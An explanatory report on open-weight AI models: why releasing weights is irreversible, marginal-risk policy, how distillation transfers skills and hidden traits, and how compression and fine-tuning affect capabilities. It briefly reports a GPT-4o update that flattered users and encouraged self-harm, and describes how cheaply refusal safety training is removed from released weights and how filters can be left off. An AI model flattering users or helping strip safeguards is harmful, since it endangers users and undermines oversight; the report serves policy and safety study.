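# Open-weight AI models: how capabilities persist and spread, and how the release of weights can be regulated

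## What open weights are and why their release cannot be undone

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, Mistral AI in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all published such models. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. A developer that publishes weights hands over the model itself, with all its abilities, and cannot take it back. Open models also gain abilities from closed ones through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Policymakers have been considering whether to restrict any of this since at least October 2023, when President Biden ordered a study of the question.

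### Weights, and what it takes to use them

A language model turns text into numbers, then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every possible next token, or fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, software runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly so that the predictions come closer to the examples. Nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading the weights. They are stored in a large file, which people can copy like any other.

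Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, shows how large an open-weight model can be. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are used to produce any one token. Most of the weights belong to 896 sub-networks ("experts"), and the model selects 16 of these for each token. All 896 must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The cloud company Hyperstack says the minimum Nvidia hardware is one server with eight B300 chips. It ran the model on interruptible rented capacity for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. A medium-sized firm could easily afford that, but most households could not.

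Most people who run open models run much smaller ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were about 400 times the size of others. Open-weight models therefore range from those suited to a laptop to those suited to a data centre. Software is rarely the obstacle to running either kind. The team behind vLLM, a free program for serving models, announced support for Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out (*Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). On the same day, the developer group LMSYS offered tools for running the model and training it further (*SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 2026).

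This further training, called fine-tuning, works like the original training but starts from the finished weights and uses far fewer examples. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. If W is a square table of d × d weights, the correction is the product of two thin tables, B (d × r) and A (r × d), and the altered model uses W + BA in place of W. With d = 7,168, the width of Kimi K3's attention layers, and r = 16, the trainer adjusts about 229,000 numbers instead of 51 million. Customising a finished model takes far less knowledge and computing power than building one, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in the *Background* chapter of its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024).

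The whole model still has to fit in memory during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning the largest models still takes a well-equipped team. But one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The framework, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with a developer's resources.

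### Open-weight, open-source and closed

People often call these models "open source", but for most of them the term is inaccurate. Open-source software comes with everything a user needs to study, rebuild and change it, under a licence with few conditions. For a model, that would include the training code and data as well as the weights, and most developers don't release the code or data. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. The table condenses a scale of access from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

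| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read about the model | Google's Flamingo |
| An application | Use the model inside that application | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's machines | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Weights | Download, run and alter the model | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
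| Weights, data and code | Study and repeat the training too, sometimes under licence limits | BigScience's BLOOM |

Licences vary within the open rows. DeepSeek offers its V4 models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, and Willison (2026) lists it among those that don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Its licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. A developer can enforce such terms only against people it can find and sue, so possession of the weights matters more for misuse than the wording of the licence. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade it.

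### What changes at publication

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* because OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way. If testers had found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can never take them back from the people who have downloaded them.

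Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can delete a model, which deters many casual users but does not remove copies on private disks. Some releases never depended on a central site. Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a protocol that lets users pass files directly to one another.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. The owner of a closed service can ask customers who they are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Once the model runs on someone else's machine, the developer can do none of this and cannot even trace a harmful output back to a user. But NTIA observed that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. Kimi K3 on a rented server is therefore less hidden than a small model on a laptop, although neither can be recalled.

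Some safeguards are separate from the model. Companies commonly put filters around a closed model to block dangerous requests and answers. A developer can publish such filters along with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off, which takes no skill. The same is true of labels that a service adds to text or images during generation to mark them as machine-made. Safeguards trained into the weights are copied with the file, but fine-tuning can remove many of them.

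When a closed provider fixes its model, every customer gets the fix, but a fix to open weights reaches only those who choose to install it. A company that built a product on last year's weights may go years without updating them out of inertia, and someone who wants to use a flaw will deliberately keep the version that has it.

None of this makes closed models safe. Users get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have undone safety training through the fine-tuning services that closed providers sell. But a closed provider can still respond once it finds out about the problem.

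### What openness is good for

The case for publishing weights rests on these same facts. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines can use it on confidential records without sending them to anyone, because no outsider monitors the machines. A customer that holds the weights need not fear that a supplier will withdraw the model, suddenly change it or raise the price, because the release cannot be undone. A regulator cannot remove the risk without also removing the benefit, since both come from the user's independence from the developer.

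Open weights most clearly benefit research. Some studies of how models work internally require the weights and cannot be done through an API, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the best at the time. Testers can also check a developer's claims independently. Another argument is that open weights lower prices and increase competition, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and publication lets others start from the finished product. A small firm can adapt a model to legal drafting, and a university can adapt one to a language that no large company serves. DeepSeek sells access to V4 through its own API but also gives away the weights, so rival hosts can undercut its price.

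The value of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to openness under certain conditions, found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and relied instead on estimates for open-source software and open science. Those are weak proxies, because open-weight models cost much more to make and run. Tse and colleagues give the fullest list of benefits, but one of the two organisations behind it publishes open models as its business. The evidence for the research benefit is stronger, because it can be seen in published papers.

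### Three meanings of "retention"

Arguments about open models often depend on whether capabilities "persist", a word with more than one meaning. It can refer to how much of a teacher model's capability a student model retains after distillation. Researchers measure this by giving both models the same test. If the teacher scores 80 and the student scores 60, the student has retained three quarters of the teacher's score on that test, though the fraction may be quite different on another. "Persist" can also refer to how much capability a model retains after someone compresses it, fine-tunes it or tries to remove a piece of knowledge from it. This is measured by comparing the same model before and after the change.

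Whether the public keeps a capability after a release depends on whether copies of the model exist and whether anyone has the means to run them, not on a score. NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter refers to this kind of persistence when it warns that, once a capability has appeared in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it completely from the open ecosystem.

Evidence about one does not settle the others. The student above lost a quarter of its teacher's score, but if its developer publishes it, the public keeps everything that remains. If a laboratory finds a perfect way to delete knowledge of pathogens from a finished model, it can remove that knowledge from the next version, but everyone who has the old version will still have it.

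### Marginal risk

If a release cannot be reversed, the decision has to be made beforehand, and it is usually judged by marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what closed models, existing open models and other sources already make possible. Under NTIA's test, a release adds marginal risk only if the model is riskier with open weights than it would be closed, riskier than other technology such as search engines or less capable AI models, and adds risk beyond that of the open models already available.

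OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b shows how much the effect of a release depends on which other open models are already available. Before publishing the model, the company tested it on practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, which a would-be weapon maker might lack. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. On this test, the release added little, because anyone who wanted that level of help without supervision could already get it. If DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had kept their models closed, the same release would have added a great deal, because the only equally capable models would have been offered through services that filter answers and can shut a user out.

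The best models on that test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So the marginal risk was small even though the models' absolute ability was high, and marginal risk does not measure absolute ability. NTIA itself cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Small increases also add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model three points better than the best open one before it, every release looks minor, but the public gains thirty points in total. This seems to be the most serious objection to judging releases one at a time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes it in general terms.

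Risk is also hard to measure. Test scores are only a proxy for harm, and Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with what is already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves unresolved how much risk open models add over closed ones.

### What the US government concluded in 2024

NTIA studied the question under Biden's Executive Order 14110, received 332 public comments and reported on 30 July 2024. Its *Policy Approaches* chapter compared three options. Restricting weights might keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile states, but it would slow safety research, could drive talent abroad and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. The opposite option was to accept or promote openness. Minimal government action would burden developers least, and incentives such as subsidies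 could give researchers more access to models, but either would leave the government poorly placed to notice problems. NTIA chose the middle option, continuous monitoring, and accepted that it would cost the government and companies money.

NTIA found that the evidence at the time justified neither restricting open weights nor promising never to restrict them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one, if necessary by limiting access to weights. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many of the risks. It recommended monitoring, among other things, the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open model doing so.

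This lead time matters because restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model, while most of the research that could justify them uses models that are already out. NTIA stated this problem but did not solve it. A government that waits for proof from open models will get it too late, but a government that acts on closed models alone must guess how soon, and in what form, the open version will come. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, so NTIA's report is now a record of what officials thought the evidence supported in mid-2024, when open models were far weaker.

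Publication is one of several stages at which someone can intervene. A developer that distils first needs a stronger model's outputs, and that model's owner controls access to them. Developers then need computing power, which depends on chip makers, cloud companies and the states that license exports. During training, the developer chooses the model's data and safeguards, and it then uses test results to help decide whether to publish. Until publication, a handful of companies and governments can still stop or change the process. Afterwards, platforms and cloud services can refuse to host the model, but any law governing its use has to deal with everyone who already holds a copy, in whatever country they are.

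## What distillation passes from one model to another

Engineers first used distillation to make AI cheaper to run. The averaged predictions of several large models are usually better than those of any single model, but running them all for every user costs too much. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that one small model could learn to reproduce the predictions of a group. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) generalized the method and named it distillation. Developers now distil language models in several ways, some of which need only the answers that any paying customer receives.

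### Matching the teacher's probabilities

An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a BMW has a very small chance of mistaking it for a garbage truck, but is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A human-written label records only the right answer, while the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are closer to the right one, so a student that learns to reproduce them learns more from each example.

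Inside the model, each possible answer i has a score, zᵢ. The model turns the scores into probabilities with a formula that contains a setting T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose three answers have scores of 6, 3 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1, their probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order is the same, but the unlikely answers now carry enough weight to affect the student's training. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

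L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the student's, both at temperature T. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Each training step raises the student's score for an answer if qᵢ is below pᵢ and lowers it if qᵢ is above. These corrections shrink as the temperature rises, and the factor T² compensates for that. This matters because developers often add a second loss for getting the true label right, and the balance between the two should not depend on the temperature. In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the student makes the comparison at every position in the text.

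Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the larger one's outputs, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. It recognised 996 after they corrected its bias against answering "3", though this figure is slightly inflated because they tuned the correction on the test images. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. Distillation can therefore teach a student about a subject that its training examples leave out.

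### Learning from the teacher's text

Customers of a closed model mostly receive text and see few of the probabilities behind it. A developer can still collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and fine-tune the student on them, just as it would on text written by people.

Training on the teacher's text is a noisier version of matching its probabilities. Each token in the text is a random draw in which token i comes up with probability pᵢ, and the student's loss on that token is −log qᵢ. Over many draws, the average loss approaches −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is the formula above at a temperature of 1. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that this temperature works best for language models. With enough text, the student is therefore trained toward the same target. A provider that withholds its model's probabilities makes distillation slower and more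 expensive but does not prevent it.

Text also lets the developer choose the questions and throw away bad answers. This helps most with reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out its working before it answers. The student can then learn each step instead of only the final answer. If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check the teacher's result, so the developer can collect several traces, keep only those that reach the right answer, and train the student on work that is better than the teacher's average.

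A student trained only on the teacher's text learns to continue what the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. After one early mistake, it may be in a position that its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by training the student on its own attempts. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) describes this in its subtitle as learning from self-generated mistakes. The teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's attempt, and the student adjusts its own probabilities towards them. In a cruder version, the teacher scores or corrects the attempt as a whole.

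| Method | What the student learns from | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities on existing text | The teacher's weights or full probabilities |
| Sampled text | The teacher's finished answers | Answers only |
| Reasoning traces | Answers with the working written out | Answers that include the working |
| Student's attempts, scored token by token | The teacher's probabilities on the student's text | The teacher's weights or full probabilities |
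| Student's attempts, graded as a whole | The teacher's marks or corrections | Answers only |

Anyone who has the teacher model's weights can use all five methods. Outsiders who distil from a closed model, as American companies allege some Chinese developers have done, are mostly limited to the text it generates.

Some transfer happens without anyone querying the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, discloses that the web pages used to train R1's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepts that its model may have gained knowledge from them indirectly, but denies deliberately adding such material in the final phase of the base model's training.

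### Measuring what the student retains

Dividing the student's score by the teacher's gives distillation credit for everything the student could do already. A second measure avoids this by taking the share of the gap that distillation closed:

(student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the teacher, a group of ten networks, classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly. A single network scored 58.9% with ordinary training and 60.8% with distillation. The distilled network therefore retained 99.5% of the teacher's score, but the ordinary network already reached 96.4% of it. Distillation closed 86% of the gap between the ordinary network and the teacher, or 1.9 of 2.2 points.

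DeepSeek's paper reports a larger test, in which the company fine-tuned six open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on about 800,000 samples each. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning traces that DeepSeek had filtered for correctness, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

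The paper does not give the students' scores before distillation, so the share of the gap closed cannot be calculated exactly. For the 32-billion-weight student, the table uses a stand-in as the "before" value. This is the score of a model that DeepSeek trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, using reinforcement learning without a teacher. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The tests are AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics competition), MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

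| Test | Teacher (R1) | 32B, distilled | 32B, reinforcement learning only | Student ÷ teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 91% | 78% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 | 87% | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 | 87% | 66% |

On MATH-500 the student scores almost as high as its teacher, but distillation closed less than half of the gap that reinforcement learning had left. The last column probably underestimates the effect of distillation, because the untrained base model presumably scored lower than the version with reinforcement learning, and measuring from that lower score would raise every figure.

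The share retained also depends on which version of the teacher is used for comparison. DeepSeek collected the reasoning traces from an earlier version of R1, which scored 74.0 on AIME. The 32-billion-weight student retained 98% of that version's score, compared with 91% of the later version's.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The distilled 32-billion-weight model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on all four tests, by 2.7 to 25.6 points, even though the reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps. The gap may be wider for smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-weight model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, because the model repeated itself as its answers grew longer. A later attempt on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model of the same size, reached 22.3. The distilled 7-billion-weight model scored 55.5, though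 it had some advantage because it started from a newer version of that model.

Distillation was also cheap once the teacher existed. DeepSeek estimates that it spent $10,000 on computing to create the samples, against $284,000 on the other stages of training R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero. Neither figure includes the cost of the base model. Distillation spares later developers much of the cost of reaching a level that someone else has already reached, but DeepSeek concludes that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

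Further training could also raise the students' scores. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would improve the models substantially, but left that step to others. Because it published the students' weights, anyone with enough computing power could try it.

### What determines how much passes over

The student's size has the clearest effect. The table gives each student's score as a percentage of R1's. The last row shows DeepSeek's own base model, which the company fine-tuned on the same samples as one stage in building R1.

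| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 36 | 86 | 47 | 26 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70 | 95 | 69 | 57 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 63 | 92 | 69 | 60 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 87 | 97 | 83 | 81 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 91 | 97 | 87 | 87 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 88 | 97 | 91 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion | 98 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

Within the Qwen family, each larger model does at least as well as the next smaller one. Size is a poorer guide across families, since the 70-billion-weight Llama does worse on AIME than a Qwen model less than half its size. What the base model learned before distillation evidently matters too. In the last row, teacher and student were trained from the same base model, which may have contributed to the near-perfect results along with size.

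These figures count against a claim by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, that distillation and related techniques can compress trillion-weight models with less than 2% loss of capability. They want governments to make leading laboratories release small distilled versions of their models, with between 0.5% and 5% of the original's weights. R1's 32-billion-weight student is near the top of that range, and it lost 3% of the teacher's score on the easiest test and 13% on two of the others. The paper's estimate that distilling an 8-billion-weight model costs about $12,000 does fit with DeepSeek's experience that distillation is cheap.

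How much of a teacher's ability a student gains depends as much on the skill as on the student's size. The smallest student kept 86% of its teacher's score on MATH-500 but only 26% on LiveCodeBench. It had started from a model specialised in mathematics, and almost half of the samples were mathematical. Only in mathematics did it outperform leading closed models, a result DeepSeek calls remarkable for so small a model. It scored 28.9 on AIME against 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but 16.9 on LiveCodeBench against GPT-4o's 32.9. Its 47% on GPQA Diamond overstates how much ability it gained, because the questions have four options and guessing would score 25, while the student scored 33.8.

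To separate the effects of teacher and data, Busbridge and colleagues trained a large number of teacher–student pairs, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They measured each model by its cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that it gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. In simplified form, their law is

L(student) = L(teacher) + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

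where N is the number of weights in the student and D the number of tokens used for distillation. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments, and g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve alone. The law predicted the students' cross-entropy to within about 1%.

According to the law, as the student grows and is trained on more text, the second term shrinks towards zero and the student's cross-entropy approaches its teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L(teacher), so a small, well-trained teacher is as useful as a larger one with the same cross-entropy, and it costs less to run. A few students in the experiments did better than their teachers, which the printed formula cannot reproduce because its second term is always positive.

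A better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, g rises because the teacher becomes harder for the student to imitate. Past a certain point, the increase in g outweighs the benefit of a lower L(teacher), and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A developer training a small student may therefore get better results from a mid-level teacher than from the best model on the market.

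More data helps the student, but it also shrinks distillation's advantage over ordinary training, which always caught up in these experiments given enough text and computing power. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget stayed below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer with a limited budget meets both conditions when it distills a stronger competitor's existing model.

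The study is a limited guide to how developers copy closed models. It covered models that learned to match a teacher model's full probabilities during their initial training, on English web text, and the largest were far smaller than today's leading models. Fine-tuning a finished model on a few billion tokens of reasoning traces is a different procedure, and no comparable law for it has as much experimental support.

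### Copied style and copied reasoning

Two years before R1, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that distilling closed models into open ones made the open models better at following instructions and gave them the style and persona of the model they copied. The imitation models still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid raters had trouble seeing the difference, so the imitation models looked closer to ChatGPT than they were. The paper concluded that a company with a powerful base model has an advantage that competitors cannot remove through imitation, but that if two companies have equally good base models, either can easily mimic the other's behaviour.

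A likely reason is that an ordinary chat answer shows its tone and layout in every sentence but contains few facts and little of the reasoning behind them. A student model can match the tone after relatively few examples, but it can learn only the facts and methods that appear in the answers. Human judges who see fluent, confident prose may not check whether it is right.

Results from models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 overturned the earlier conclusion about coding and problem solving. DeepSeek trained these models on R1's full step-by-step solutions, filtered for correct results, and tested them on problems whose answers a program could check. It also started from better base models than the earlier work had. Because DeepSeek changed all of this at once, its results don't show how much each change contributed.

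The base model still matters. The 32-billion-weight model reached 47.0 on AIME through reinforcement learning without any teacher, so it must already have had much of the necessary knowledge. DeepSeek likewise concludes that base models in general have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" before any such training. On this reading, reasoning traces mainly teach a student to use what it already has by working step by step, checking results and trying another approach when one fails. This agrees with the 2023 paper's conclusion about base models, and it means that a developer cannot turn a weak base model into a strong model through distillation. But the developer need not build the strong base itself. DeepSeek's six students all began as open-weight models from other companies.

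The 2023 finding about facts has not been overturned. DeepSeek tested its students on reasoning and published no scores for their factual recall. R1 answered only 30.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, so it would have been a poor source of such facts.

### Refusals and hidden traits

Distillation can pass on a teacher's behavior as well as its skills, most obviously through the training examples. A student will learn to refuse dangerous requests if its samples include such refusals, but has little opportunity to learn this if the developer leaves them out. Three quarters of DeepSeek's samples were mathematics or code, where a teacher rarely has reason to refuse. Hazardous skills can pass to the student in the same way as harmless ones, to the extent that the teacher's answers contain them. Because distillation is selective, developers can also use it protectively,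 to make unlearning last.

Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student even when no training example displays them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025; summarised in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, 2026) showed this experimentally. The researchers instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write sequences of whole numbers. They then removed the instruction and any recognisable clue from the data and fine-tuned a student on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too.

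The explanation depends on the teacher and student having started as the same model. If their shared starting weights are w, the teacher's weights are w + d, where d is a small change that includes the preference for owls. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts at w and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction and d is dᵀJᵀJd, or |Jd|², which cannot be negative. So whatever the inputs are about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. This is not guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

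*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) tests this explanation on a network small enough to examine closely. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and also produces three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learns only to match those three outputs on random noise, yet it can then recognise digits. The paper attributes this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights, which lets the student's training use changes in the teacher that are unrelated to the noise.

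Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later reported transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and architecture. In some of its experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities on their own text, which gives them far more information than a list of numbers does. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than within one model. A shared start seems to make hidden transfer much stronger, but it doesn't seem to be strictly required.

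The amount of data matters for traits as it does for skills. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) compares students of a teacher that has a particular trait, such as a preference for a certain animal or plant, with matched students of a teacher that lacks it. With more samples, the difference between the two groups could become easier to detect, though not necessarily for every trait. A model distilled on hundreds of thousands of samples may therefore pick up more of its teacher's peculiarities than small experiments suggest.

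Traits can also outlast several rounds of distillation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the teacher of the next. The trait weakened sharply in the first round, then faded slowly over nine more. If that trend continued, a probe for the trait would still register about half of the original teacher's level after thirty generations. All the models had the same starting point, so the result may not hold when one company's model is distilled into another's.

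The evidence gives little reason to expect an open model trained on a closed model's outputs to acquire its refusals along with its skills. The two models usually have different origins, which weakens hidden transfer, and the student's developer chooses the training examples and can leave out refusals. Most of the experiments also tested harmless preferences, and a tendency to refuse may transfer differently.

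It may also be difficult to separate a trait from a skill after distillation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) represents the average change to the student's weights as au + bc + r, where u is the direction that carries the trait, c is a direction that carries skills useful across several tasks, and r is whatever serves only one task. It assumes, without testing this, that the skill makes up at least as much of the change as the trait does. The directions u and c can overlap, and if they do, a developer that cancels the change along u to remove an unwanted trait will also lose some of the skill it wanted from distillation.

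## What capabilities and safeguards survive in released weights

People who download a model usually modify it by shrinking it to fit their hardware, training it further or connecting it to search engines and other tools. These changes leave most of the model's skills intact but often remove the refusals it was trained to give. Researchers have tried to protect released weights by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, by removing knowledge from finished models and by making the weights hard to retrain.

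### Compression

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, while 4 bits can represent only 16. Suppose the weights in one small group lie between −0.7 and 0.7. At 4 bits, the software can space the values 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. At 8 bits, the spacing is about 0.0055 and the same weight becomes 0.2315. The rounded model still works because each of its calculations adds up thousands of products, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If n rounding errors are independent, their total typically grows in proportion to √n, not n.

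Pruning removes weights. Deleting scattered weights saves little memory unless the software can store the gaps compactly. Deleting whole layers, or whole experts from a model like Kimi K3, makes the file smaller straight away, but the model gets worse at any skill that relied on those parts.

The table shows how much memory the weights alone take up at each precision. A running model needs somewhat more.

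| Bits per weight | 32 billion weights | 70 billion weights | 2.8 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 GB | 140 GB | 5,600 GB |
| 8 | 32 GB | 70 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 4 | 16 GB | 35 GB | 1,400 GB |

The 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 needs a data-centre chip when its weights are stored at 16 bits each, but at 4 bits it fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Models generally lose little ability at 8 bits and somewhat more at 4, and the losses tend to grow quickly below that. The loss also depends on the rounding method and the test, so no single figure applies to every model. A compressed model may chat as well as before but fail more often on long calculations, where one wrong token can make everything after it wrong.

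Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights only in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, so anyone who tests the official weights, as Agarwal (2026) did in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, is measuring what the model can do after compression. Hyperstack lists eight B300 chips as the minimum hardware. Together they have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so the model fits on one server at 4 bits but would not fit at 8.

Compression can also damage safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists quantisation and pruning among the changes that can make a model less safe. Someone who only wants a smaller model may end up with one that refuses less.

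### How easily refusals come off

A model learns to refuse late in training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. Refusal training mainly changes when the model uses that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that likens the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around unchanged abilities. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training by training the model a little more.

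Removing a released model's safety training costs very little. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who did it to Meta's Llama 2 70B for less than $200 of computing. In 2026 Yong and colleagues did the same to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 for about $500, and the model appeared to keep nearly all its abilities, according to a summary of their work in Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* OpenAI's researchers also trained their own model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its refusals fell to almost zero, while its scores on general tests such as GPQA held up.

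Most people who want an unrestricted model do not have to remove the refusals themselves, because others have already published thousands of such models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Refusals still deter casual misuse of the official version and help businesses keep their chatbots out of trouble, but they do little to stop someone trying to get around them.

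### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

The reasoning behind data filtering is that further training cannot uncover knowledge a model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the complete data and removed documents related to biological weapons before training the others.

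The researchers began with a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 specialist documents. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier could then identify which of the rest were really about hazardous biology. Running it took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. But the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so in the main stage of training they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught. This removed 8.4% of all documents, including many harmless ones.

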